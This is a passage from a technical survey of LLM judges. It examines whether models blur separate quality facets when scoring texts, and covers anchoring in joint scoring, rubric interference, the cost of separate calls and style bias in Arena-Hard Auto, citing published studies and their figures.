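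People can also disagree about these facets. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) tried the same four in an earlier experiment, but its annotators' agreement was close to zero, and they seemed to struggle with the subtler distinctions. The paper kept only coherence and consistency.

### GPT-3.5's facet scores

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate the SummEval summaries. Their best prompt asked for a short analysis before the score. They ran it 20 times per summary at a temperature of 1 and averaged the scores.

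Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores for one facet sometimes correlated better with human scores for a different facet than with human scores for the same facet. They give fluency and relevance as examples. Most correlations between GPT-3.5's facet scores were also significantly higher than the matching correlations between human scores. The researchers also found comments about other facets in the model's analyses.

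GPT-4 predicted the human scores better than GPT-3.5, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, but its facet scores seemed even less distinct from one another. Greater accuracy and less distinct facets also went together in the originality experiment. Prometheus, an open-weight model trained specifically for evaluation, predicted the human scores poorly, with an average correlation of 0.34, and also did badly at keeping the facets distinct.

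These correlations suggest homogenisation, but both patterns could also have other causes. The SummEval experts agreed least on fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two and got an average alpha of 0.57 for fluency and 0.42 for relevance, against 0.60 for coherence and 0.75 for consistency. A model's relevance scores could correlate better with human coherence scores than with human relevance scores simply because the latter are noisier. Averaging 20 runs also reduces random error in the model's scores, which alone raises the correlations between its facets.

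### One example, five examples

Hu and colleagues also added scored examples to the prompt and concluded that this made GPT-3.5 worse, but it did so only with some prompts. The figures below are correlations with human scores, averaged over the four facets.

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.456 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.487 |

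The paper's headline results for one and five examples, 0.37 and 0.49, come from the prompt that asks for an analysis first, so they should be compared with that prompt's baseline of 0.515. One example reduced the model's accuracy considerably, and five reduced it slightly. Comparing 0.487 with the score-only baseline of 0.400 would make five examples look helpful, but only by attributing the benefit of the analysis to the examples.

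With one example, accuracy fell on all four facets. With five examples, it rose for fluency, from 0.41 to 0.47, and fell for the other three. In the score-only prompt, five examples helped on average, mostly because the correlation for consistency rose from 0.35 to 0.54.

GPT-3.5 itself wrote the analyses in the examples. If those analyses already mixed the facets together, the examples would have demonstrated that mixing. Hu and colleagues speculate that facet confusion caused the poor results, but they measured how examples affected accuracy, not how they affected the correlations between facets. These results therefore can't confirm or contradict the originality experiment's main finding.

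### Damaging one facet at a time

To get around the ambiguity of correlations, Hu and colleagues edited texts so that only one facet got worse, and then checked which scores fell. The test had five steps:

1. They read about 300 papers and settled on 11 facets, some of which contain others. Readability contains coherence and simplicity, for example, and overall quality contains everything.
2. They assembled 1,000 good texts: summaries of news and dialogues, paraphrases, and descriptions of data tables. GPT-3.5 scored these close to 5 on every facet, so there was plenty of room for scores to fall.
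3. They devised 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one facet. Simple rules handled four kinds, such as misspelling words or deleting a sentence. GPT-4 carried out the other 14, following examples that the researchers had written by hand.
4. Forty annotators compared originals with edited versions and judged whether each facet had got worse. An edit counted as a test of a facet only if the annotators' verdict matched what the researchers expected.
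5. The model scored every text on every facet, with a separate prompt for each, and the researchers subtracted the edited text's score from the original's.

A score should fall if the edit damaged that facet or something the facet contains. Otherwise it should stay where it was.

One of the original texts summarises a chat in which Josh can't decide which tablet to buy. Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that he can get a Samsung more cheaply. In one edited version, Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns Josh against Samsung. The summary now contradicts the chat, so its score for non-contradiction should drop. Its grammar is still fine, and the prompt's definition of grammaticality included an instruction to disregard content and meaning.

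The table shows how much GPT-3.5's scores dropped on average, across all the texts, for this kind of edit and for spelling mistakes. The scores that should have fallen are in bold.

| Score | Drop after a conflicting fact | Drop after spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction | **3.68** | 1.22 |
| Faithfulness | **3.49** | 0.69 |
| Grammaticality | 2.78 | **3.65** |
| Fluency | 2.80 | **3.27** |
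| Coherence | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Simplicity | 2.54 | 1.30 |
| Overall quality | **3.09** | **1.70** |

An edit that introduced a false statement lowered a text's grammar score by nearly three points on a five-point scale. This is hard to explain unless the model failed to distinguish the facets. The texts before and after the edit were otherwise nearly identical, so a real link between accuracy and grammar could not have caused the drop. Each facet also had its own prompt, so the model could not have copied an earlier score.

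Spelling mistakes also affected the scores for other facets, but much less. Grammaticality fell more than five times as much as faithfulness. GPT-3.5 separated the facets even better when the edit inserted invented details that didn't contradict the source. Its score for non-hallucination, which penalises claims that the source can't confirm, fell by 2.17, while grammaticality fell by only 0.41. So the model could score facets separately, and how well it did so depended on the kind of fault.

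The model also penalised damaged summaries too little. Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by just 0.15, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by 0.11. Human annotators also missed flaws, often overlooking repetition even though the definition of fluency mentioned it.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage. Deleting a sentence, for instance, lowered its overall quality score by 0.77, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But it was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on only a fifth of the texts, which still included thousands of edited ones. Prometheus hardly distinguished between facets.

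Better instructions did little to fix this. Hu and colleagues wrote five definitions of each facet, from a bare name to a detailed description, and GPT-3.5 gave very similar scores with all of them. Facet scores were somewhat more alike when the definitions were brief. Scores still fell together when the prompt left the criterion blank, which suggests that the model applies a default standard of quality that gives heavy weight to grammar and contradictions. The researchers also told the model to consider only the stated facet, had it list specific errors before scoring, had it check its own evaluation, and gave it the definitions of the other facets for contrast. Each helped a little in places, but none had a significant effect overall.

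The weakest part of the test is the human check, which covered one text from each of the four datasets. GPT-4 may sometimes have damaged more than it was supposed to, but its edits seem very unlikely to have regularly introduced enough bad grammar to account for a drop of 2.78 points.

### Subtler edits and newer models

In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied similar logic to seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested only one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by removing "may". Control edits changed only the wording, word order or formatting. Three people judged whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, and 342 of 478 edits passed that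 check.

Chen and colleagues then calculated invariance, the share of control edits that left the model's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaning-changing edits that altered it. Both are necessary because a model that gives every claim the same verdict has perfect invariance but zero sensitivity.

The models averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. The high invariance is partly by design, because each model gave a graded score and the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that invariance would be at least 0.90. At that cut-off, the models missed about two thirds of the changes they should have caught. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Strengthening a quantifier changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, but removing a hedge did so only 21% of the time.

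This looks like the opposite of GPT-3.5's problem, but the edits were much subtler, often changing only a word or two. The study also scored only one quality, so it can't show whether facets merge. It is relevant here mostly for method. A facet score that never changed would pass all of Hu and colleagues' checks for unwanted drops, so a test of facet scores has to include damage that should lower the score.

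### Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5

Haldar and colleagues returned to the SummEval summaries, using the roughly 27-billion-parameter versions of two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each facet had its own prompt, which gave SummEval's definition and described what each score from 1 to 5 means, but included no scored examples. Separate prompts rule out the order effects that appear on these summaries when a model gives several scores in one answer.

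The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" to "5", instead of using the number it would have printed. They took the probability-weighted average and rounded it. If a model gave a 20% probability to 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the average would be 4.1 and the score 4.

They then calculated alpha between each pair of facets, as they had for the human raters. Some pairs had negative values, which cancel out positive ones in an average, so they also averaged the absolute values.

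| Raters | Mean alpha between facets | Mean absolute alpha | Range over the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| Crowd | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | −0.42 to 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.30 to 0.28 |

By this measure, both models separated the facets about as much as the experts did and far more than the crowd did, but the models grouped the facets differently from the experts. The experts gave similar scores for consistency and fluency, the pair with the lowest alpha for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's most similar scores were for coherence and fluency, with an alpha of 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts.

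These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.99 from the originality experiment, so the difference doesn't show that homogenisation has gone away. The 0.99 is a Pearson correlation, which ignores a constant offset between two facets, while a large enough offset can make alpha negative. If four summaries get 2, 3, 2 and 3 for coherence and 4, 5, 4 and 5 for fluency, the correlation is 1 but alpha, with disagreements weighted by their squared size, is −0.40.

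A similar effect probably occurs in the real data. The experts gave a 4 or 5 to about 90% of summaries for consistency and for fluency, but to only 69% for relevance and 49% for coherence. Their two close pairs are the facets with similar score levels. Gemma 3 gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency, which would lower alpha for that pair however similarly it ranked the summaries on both facets. The comparison with the crowd is less open to this objection, since the crowd's most common score was 4 on every facet.

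The alphas show that neither model simply gave each summary the same score on all four facets, but they don't show that the facets ranked the summaries differently, which is the question Hu and colleagues' correlations addressed. Pearson correlations between facet scores within each model, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, would make the two studies much easier to compare. Until someone publishes them, it is unclear how much of the apparent improvement since GPT-3.5 comes from the models and how much from the change of statistic. Haldar and colleagues also used no scored examples, so their results don't show whether examples would have made these models' facet scores more alike.

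### Evidence from inside the models

Haldar and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the models just before they give a score. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations (5,376 in Gemma 3). Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries of the longer list, called features, more often correspond to something specific. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 had 16,384 features, of which about 45 were active for a typical summary.

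The researchers recorded the features at the last position of each prompt, at layer 53 of 62 in Gemma 3 and 64 in Qwen 3.5. For each facet, they split 1,280 summaries into good ones, with a median expert score of 4 or 5, and bad ones, with 3 or below. They then looked for features that were active disproportionately often on one group. To measure the imbalance, they used Cohen's $h$:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\right)$$

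Here $p$ is the share of the feature's activations that fall on good summaries, and $\pi_0$ is the share of all summaries that are good. Suppose a feature is active on 100 summaries, 65 of which have good coherence. Since 48.6% of all summaries have good coherence, $h$ is 0.33. Haldar and colleagues called a feature selective if $|h|$ was above 0.2 and the difference was statistically significant.

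This left between 42 and 87 selective features per facet. When the researchers shuffled the expert scores among the summaries and searched again, they found only about two to six, so most of the selective features are not due to chance.

To test whether the facets had different features, they split the summaries into two halves, selected features on each half, and calculated what fraction of the smaller set also appeared in the other. The two sets for a single facet won't match perfectly, because the halves contain different summaries. Over 50 random splits, the average overlap for the same facet was 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different facets.

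The facets therefore have partly separate features, more clearly so in Qwen 3.5 than in Gemma 3. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models *apply* the facets separately, because the researchers selected coherence features using experts' coherence scores and consistency features using their consistency scores. Different expert scores would have picked out different features even if a model's activations had been the same whichever facet the prompt named. A cleaner test would keep the expert scores fixed and change only the facet in the prompt.

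The features contain a lot of information about quality. Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the experts' scores from the selective features, and tested them on the remaining 320 summaries. The table shows alpha with the experts' median score.

| Facet | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
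| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe beat the model's reported score in seven of eight cases, although the two relevance margins are small enough to be noise. In every case, a facet's own features also predicted its scores slightly better than the combined features of all four facets did. So the activations contain some facet-specific information that is missing from the reported scores.

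It is unclear whether the models use that information when they score. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they did not alter any features to see whether the scores changed. Automatically generated descriptions of Gemma 3's selective features don't help much either, because they mostly mention things like numbers and computer code.

### Distinct but wrong

Fluency shows that a model can give a facet its own pattern of scores and still get the scores wrong. Both models agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance, with alphas of −0.419 and −0.106.

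The main problem was the level of the fluency scores. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so giving every summary a 5 would have matched them far more often than either model did. Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%, and when they differed, the models usually scored lower. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the models to penalise capitalisation and formatting errors, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case, which the experts evidently overlooked.

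Before rounding, the models' fluency scores had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, so the models were not ranking the summaries backwards. Much of the error could therefore be fixed without looking inside the models. When Haldar and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the expert scores from only the five output probabilities, alpha for fluency rose to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. This closed 82% of the gap between the reported score and the probe for Gemma 3, and 71% for Qwen 3.5.

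Separating the facets made little difference to accuracy here. Over all 1,600 summaries, Gemma 3's alpha with the experts on fluency was −0.38, compared with −0.39 for the crowd workers, who hardly separated the facets.

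## Several scores requested in one answer

The models in the originality experiment wrote all four scores in one answer, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored each SummEval facet in a separate call. Joint scoring takes fewer calls, but the model's earlier scores are in its context when it generates the later ones.

### How earlier scores affect later ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including its own unfinished answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $s_1$ to $s_4$ are four scores written in that order, the probability of a particular set of scores is

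$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4\mid x)=P(s_1\mid x)\,P(s_2\mid x,s_1)\,P(s_3\mid x,s_1,s_2)\,P(s_4\mid x,s_1,s_2,s_3)$$

In separate calls, no score depends on any other, because each prompt contains only the text and one facet.

The formula allows earlier scores to influence later ones, but a model could still ignore $s_1$ when it writes $s_2$. However, models learn from text in which ratings of the same thing tend to agree, such as hotel reviews that give five stars for both service and cleanliness. A 5 already in the answer therefore probably makes another 5 more likely.

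Mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose a model misreads a sentence and gives a summary 2 for coherence instead of 4. In a separate call for fluency, it might read the sentence correctly. In a joint answer, it generates the fluency score from text that includes the mistaken 2. If that score is also too low, the errors correlate, which raises the observed correlation between the facets.

Joint scoring can't fully explain the originality result, because the models scored jointly both with and without examples. The originality score came first, and the examples may have strengthened its influence on the later scores, but the researchers didn't test this by requesting each score in a separate call.

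### Four scores from GPT-4

An early demonstration came from Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 rate the SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in one answer. Consistency scores were much higher for summaries with coherence scores above 5 than for those with coherence scores below 5.

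GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, after people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen.

A simple model gives an idea of how strong the anchoring would have to be. Suppose the second score is a weighted average of the first score, with weight $w$, and the score the model would have given in a separate call. If the two separate scores have the same spread and correlate at $\rho$, the joint scores correlate at

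$$r = \frac{w+(1-w)\rho}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.315, the human value, a weight of one half gives a correlation of 0.81. A correlation of 0.979 requires a weight of about 0.81, so the second score would be mostly a copy of the first. If GPT-4's separate scores already correlated at 0.80, the weight would still have to be about two thirds.

But $\rho$ is unknown, because Stureborg and colleagues don't report the correlation between GPT-4's scores from separate calls. It may have been high, since GPT-4 also had trouble keeping facets apart when Hu and colleagues tested it with a separate prompt for each one. The human correlation is also low partly because the experts gave nearly every summary a 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The gap between 0.315 and 0.979 therefore doesn't measure the effect of joint scoring.

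A second experiment, with GPT-3.5, changed the position of coherence among the four scores. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of summaries that the model and the experts rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

| Position of the coherence score | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with expert scores | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

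Coherence scores were less accurate when they came later, as anchoring would predict, but the loss was small. Ignoring ties, a fall from 0.400 to 0.359 means the model ranks about two more pairs in every hundred the wrong way round. Homogenisation could still be severe, since copied scores can be fairly accurate.

Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's joint and separate scores for the same facet. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.513 over the four facets. When GPT-4 rated the same summaries again with the same settings, alpha was 0.587. The difference was larger for relevance, the last facet in the list (0.421 against 0.589), and negligible for fluency. Joint scoring therefore changed the scores somewhat more than a rerun did, but alpha doesn't measure whether the scores for different facets moved closer together.

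They recommend asking for one score per answer. Their recommended settings did well on a second dataset, RoSE, but RoSE has only one quality to rate, so that result doesn't test this advice.

### An irrelevant earlier score

A cleaner way to test for anchoring is to put a random score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on eight models and 20 fixed texts of moderately good quality, including summaries, stories and code reviews. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The models rated each text from 0 to 5, over 192,000 calls in all.

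The added lines lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The lines also indicated that the model was rating a later attempt, so the effect doesn't come from the number alone.

Homogenisation requires the later score to rise and fall with the earlier one, so a uniform drop in ratings does not count. The evidence that later scores follow earlier ones is mixed. With one story, GPT-4.1 gave mostly 5s when the prompt had no prior score and almost entirely 4s when it had one, and the ratings were practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. With one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27 points.

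Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. Both look different if the concern is homogenisation rather than the average rating.

| Prompt | Change in average rating | Rise in rating per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard the prior score | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning did not correct the lower average, so the researchers count it as a failure. But it removed the link between the size of the prior score and the rating, which is the effect that would make facet scores track each other. Step-by-step analysis made both effects worse. These results come from a single text, and a prior score from an unnamed earlier judge differs from a facet score the model has just written itself. The same warning is worth testing on joint facet scores.

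### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the rubric

In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested joint scoring on longer rubrics. Their premise is that the verdict on one rubric item should depend only on that item and the text, whatever else is on the list. They call any departure from this rubric interference, and they describe four ways to look for it:

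- Expansion compares an item's verdict in a separate call with its verdict in a joint answer.
- Subsetting compares a short list with a longer list that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the items.
- Noise injection adds items from unrelated conversations.

The main test, expansion, included the HealthBench dataset, in which each medical conversation has its own checklist of yes-or-no items. When Qwen3-32B judged the items jointly, its verdicts matched its separate ones on every item in only 36% of the conversations, although agreement between repeat runs was 0.98 or higher. The repeat runs rule out random variation as the cause, but such high agreement is expected because the models always chose the most probable token.

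The 36% figure overstates the problem, since a single changed item counts as a failure for the whole conversation. The joint and separate verdicts agreed on 88.7% of individual items. If changes were independent, all the verdicts on a list of eight or nine items would stay the same about 36% of the time. Graded scores were less stable. On ResearchQA, where items are scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B gave the same score 72% of the time.

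Longer lists widened the gap between joint and separate scores. For Qwen3-32B on ResearchQA, the average gap was 0.20 points with two items and 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant items also changed many scores, and Qwen3-32B kept all its scores for only 20% of the ResearchQA answers. After the researchers shuffled the items, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores for 26%.

None of these figures show the direction of the changes, so they are not evidence of homogenisation. In the paper's worked example, the scores moved apart when Qwen3-14B rated three skills jointly instead of separately. The model was rating an answer to a business ethics question. In separate calls, it gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a joint answer, it gave 4, 2 and 4.

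That is only one example, which the researchers chose to show that interference works in both directions. A better test would compare the correlations between items in joint and separate scoring. This is hard to do with HealthBench, because its checklists vary from one conversation to the next, but easier with FLASK, the source of the business ethics example, which has three fixed skills. The paper doesn't report those correlations.

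### Training a model to ignore the other items

The proposed remedy, called SARA, trains a model to write joint answers that resemble its own separate ones. It doesn't need human scores. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a joint answer, with a short analysis and a verdict for each item.
2. A program cuts the answer into one analysis per item.
3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching item in its prompt, and calculates how probable each token would be in that setting.
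4. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the teacher's. A further term keeps the verdict lines and formatting intact.
5. The teacher's weights move very slightly towards those of the model in training, which keeps the target steady.

The items also appear in random order during training, sometimes with irrelevant ones mixed in. The table gives the share of samples on which joint and separate scoring agreed on every item, before and after training.

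| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains are large for graded scores and modest for yes-or-no items, where Qwen3-32B didn't improve at all. A Qwen3-14B model trained on one dataset, ResearchQA, also became more consistent on another, FLASK.

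The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In Qwen3-14B's joint answers, about 17% of the attention from the second item's analysis went to the first item's analysis before training, and about 5% after. The measurement covered only ten samples, and attention doesn't prove influence, but the result is consistent with earlier judgements affecting later ones.

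SARA uses separate verdicts as the target even when they are less accurate than joint ones, so making the two more consistent can reduce accuracy. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of items in joint answers and 72.9% in separate calls. Training lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. For the other three models, joint agreement with GPT-4.1 stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers acknowledge that seeing related items together can sometimes help a judge, and SARA cannot distinguish helpful context from harmful context.

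### Do the verdicts move closer together?

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether judges can tell which answer is better on each facet. In this benchmark, models compare two answers to a question about an image. People chose the better answer for each facet, such as completeness or factual accuracy, and on 315 of the 425 questions they preferred different answers on different facets. A judge that picks the same answer on every facet will miss all of these conflicts.

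In one example, a user asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, along with a description of his hair. The first answer gives "30s" but adds unsupported remarks about period clothing. The second gives "late 30s to early 40s", which breaks the instruction, but invents nothing. People preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini made the same choices when it judged each criterion in a separate call, but chose the first answer for both when it judged them together. Its joint analysis of factual accuracy left out the unsupported clothing remarks and repeated the criticism of the second answer's age range, which concerns completeness.

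Xiong and colleagues measured how often this happened with a score called trade-off sensitivity. A question has a conflict if people picked different winners for at least one pair of facets, and the score is the share of these questions on which the model also picked different winners for at least one of the same pairs. The joint prompt told the model to analyse each facet independently.

| Model | Open-ended questions, separate | Open-ended questions, joint | Reasoning questions, separate | Reasoning questions, joint |
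|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 38.8% | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| o4-mini | 64.6% | 58.7% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% | 62.6% | 75.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 60.7% | 78.9% | 82.6% |

This is homogenisation, and for GPT-4o it is severe. Its trade-off sensitivity was 38.8%, whereas choosing each winner by coin toss would give at least 50%, so its joint verdicts agreed with one another more than random ones would. Less random variation could also make verdicts more uniform, but it would not explain why GPT-4o judged the facets less accurately, with accuracy on the open-ended questions falling from 69.6% to 64.9%.

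GPT-5 didn't show the same problem. Its two changes, one down and one up, were each about four questions, well within the noise of a single run. Its accuracy rose by about two points on both kinds of question when it scored jointly. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 points on the reasoning questions, so a stronger model can still have the problem. The effect of joint scoring therefore depends on the model and the task, and a result for GPT-4 or GPT-4o shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models without a test.

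### The price of separate calls

A newer comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch covers accuracy and cost. Three inexpensive 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts, once with a separate call for each verdict and once with a single call for each text. The texts came from nine sets of human-scored material, including chatbot replies, chemistry answers and essays by English learners.

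| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed between joint and separate scoring | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when joint scoring was repeated on a sample | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate scoring relative to joint | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

Around half of the apparent effect of joint scoring is therefore ordinary variation between runs. The rest made little difference to accuracy. Of 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets), 16 showed the two methods to be within five percentage points of each other, and only four showed a significant difference. Joint scoring was more accurate in two of those four, by about six points each for Luna and Gemini on the learner essays. Separate scoring was more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by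 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies.

Rao and Callison-Burch don't report correlations between facets, but Luna's essay results hint at homogenisation. In separate calls, Luna matched the human score on 44.6% of essays for cohesion, but on only 13.2% for syntax, 12.0% for vocabulary and 7.8% for phraseology. In joint scoring, the match rate for cohesion fell to 32.6%, and the other three rose to between 19% and 31%. Luna generally scored these essays too low, so the match rates would change in this way if joint scoring pulled its lowest scores up towards its cohesion scores, and its cohesion scores down a little. Other explanations are possible, and only the correlations could show which is right.

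Separate scoring needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost comes from the tokens a model writes, including its hidden reasoning, and the model has to reason about every facet with either method. Providers also charge less for an opening that many prompts share. In these prompts, the facet came before the text, so Luna's provider charged full price for the text almost every time. Putting the text first would probably make separate scoring cheaper.

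The choice of model usually affects the cost more. Luna's separate verdicts cost about 0.04 cents each. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, reports a total cost of about $130 for 5,586 separate verdicts on long research answers, or 2.3 cents each. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced half of those verdicts, and Gemini's half cost about a sixth as much as Claude's.

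The accuracy results give little reason to pay for separate calls when only an overall score is needed. Separate calls are easier to justify when the facet scores matter, as in feedback to a student, because joint scoring can erase the differences between facets without changing average accuracy much. Scoring a few hundred texts jointly and separately, then comparing the facet correlations, would show whether a particular model does this.

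Scoring each facet in a separate call removes only the influence of one score on the next. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 confused facets even though each had its own prompt. Researchers have also tried separate scoring on student essays and on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, where the facets can still be correlated for reasons unrelated to the order of the answer.

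## Five facets on a chatbot benchmark

Arena-Hard Auto ranks chatbots by having an LLM evaluator compare their answers with those of a baseline chatbot. The benchmark originally used one overall verdict per comparison. Two later studies added five facets and found that most of the facets ranked the chatbots in almost the same order. But the facets were often poor predictors of the overall verdict on a single comparison, which is unexpected if facet scores are homogenised.

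### How the benchmark works

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard Auto from 200,000 questions that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where they vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

1. Software sorted the questions into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each question had, such as specificity and a need for technical accuracy.
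2. The researchers discarded low-scoring questions and topics, and took two questions from each of 250 remaining topics.
3. Each chatbot answers all 500 questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, the baseline, and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse.
4. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per chatbot.
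5. A statistical model turns those judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

The team behind *Style Outweighs Substance* rewrote the judge's prompt to ask for a verdict on five facets before the overall one:

- correctness: the facts are right and the answer follows the instructions
- completeness: the answer contains everything its audience needs
- safety: the answer leaves out anything illegal or harmful
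- conciseness: the answer doesn't ramble
- style: the vocabulary and sentences are varied, and the tone is friendly

The prompt tells the judge not to mix the facets, but their definitions overlap a little. The definitions of correctness and conciseness both mention that short answers typically score higher. The judge gives all six verdicts in one answer, with the overall verdict last, whereas the models in the originality experiment gave the overall score first.

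### Style and the overall score

Most of the chatbots the researchers tested were versions of Llama 3 8B with different training. They also tested several GPT models and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. They calculated a score for each chatbot on each facet and correlated the facet scores with the overall scores. The table averages the results over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

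| Facet | Correlation with overall score, over chatbots |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlations alone don't establish the paper's conclusion that judges give style far more weight than they should. When several facets rank chatbots similarly, small differences in noise can determine which facet correlates most strongly with the overall score. Each correlation also uses only a few system averages, which usually correlate more strongly than scores for single answers.

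The researchers therefore also edited the top-scoring chatbot's answers and measured how much of its overall score it lost. It lost 96% when the answers were rewritten sarcastically, 63% when they were heavily shortened, 13% when each contained one wrong fact, and 8% when they were made repetitive and bland. These edits differ greatly in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the factual error affected one sentence, so the results can't be used to compare the weight of style and correctness. But "style" is too broad a label for what the judge rewarded. The rubric includes both a friendly tone and varied vocabulary, and of the two, only losing the friendly tone lowered the score much.

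### Three factors behind five facets

The same paper includes a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. This analysis uses single comparisons, so it gives a better view of whether the judge separated the facets. Factor analysis treats each facet score as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables, called factors, plus a remainder of its own. With three factors and standardised scores,

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}F_1 + \lambda_{i2}F_2 + \lambda_{i3}F_3 + e_i$$

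The weights $\lambda$ are called loadings. The factors were uncorrelated here, so the squares of a facet's loadings add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain. The researchers named their three factors quality, accuracy and brevity.

| Facet | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variance explained |
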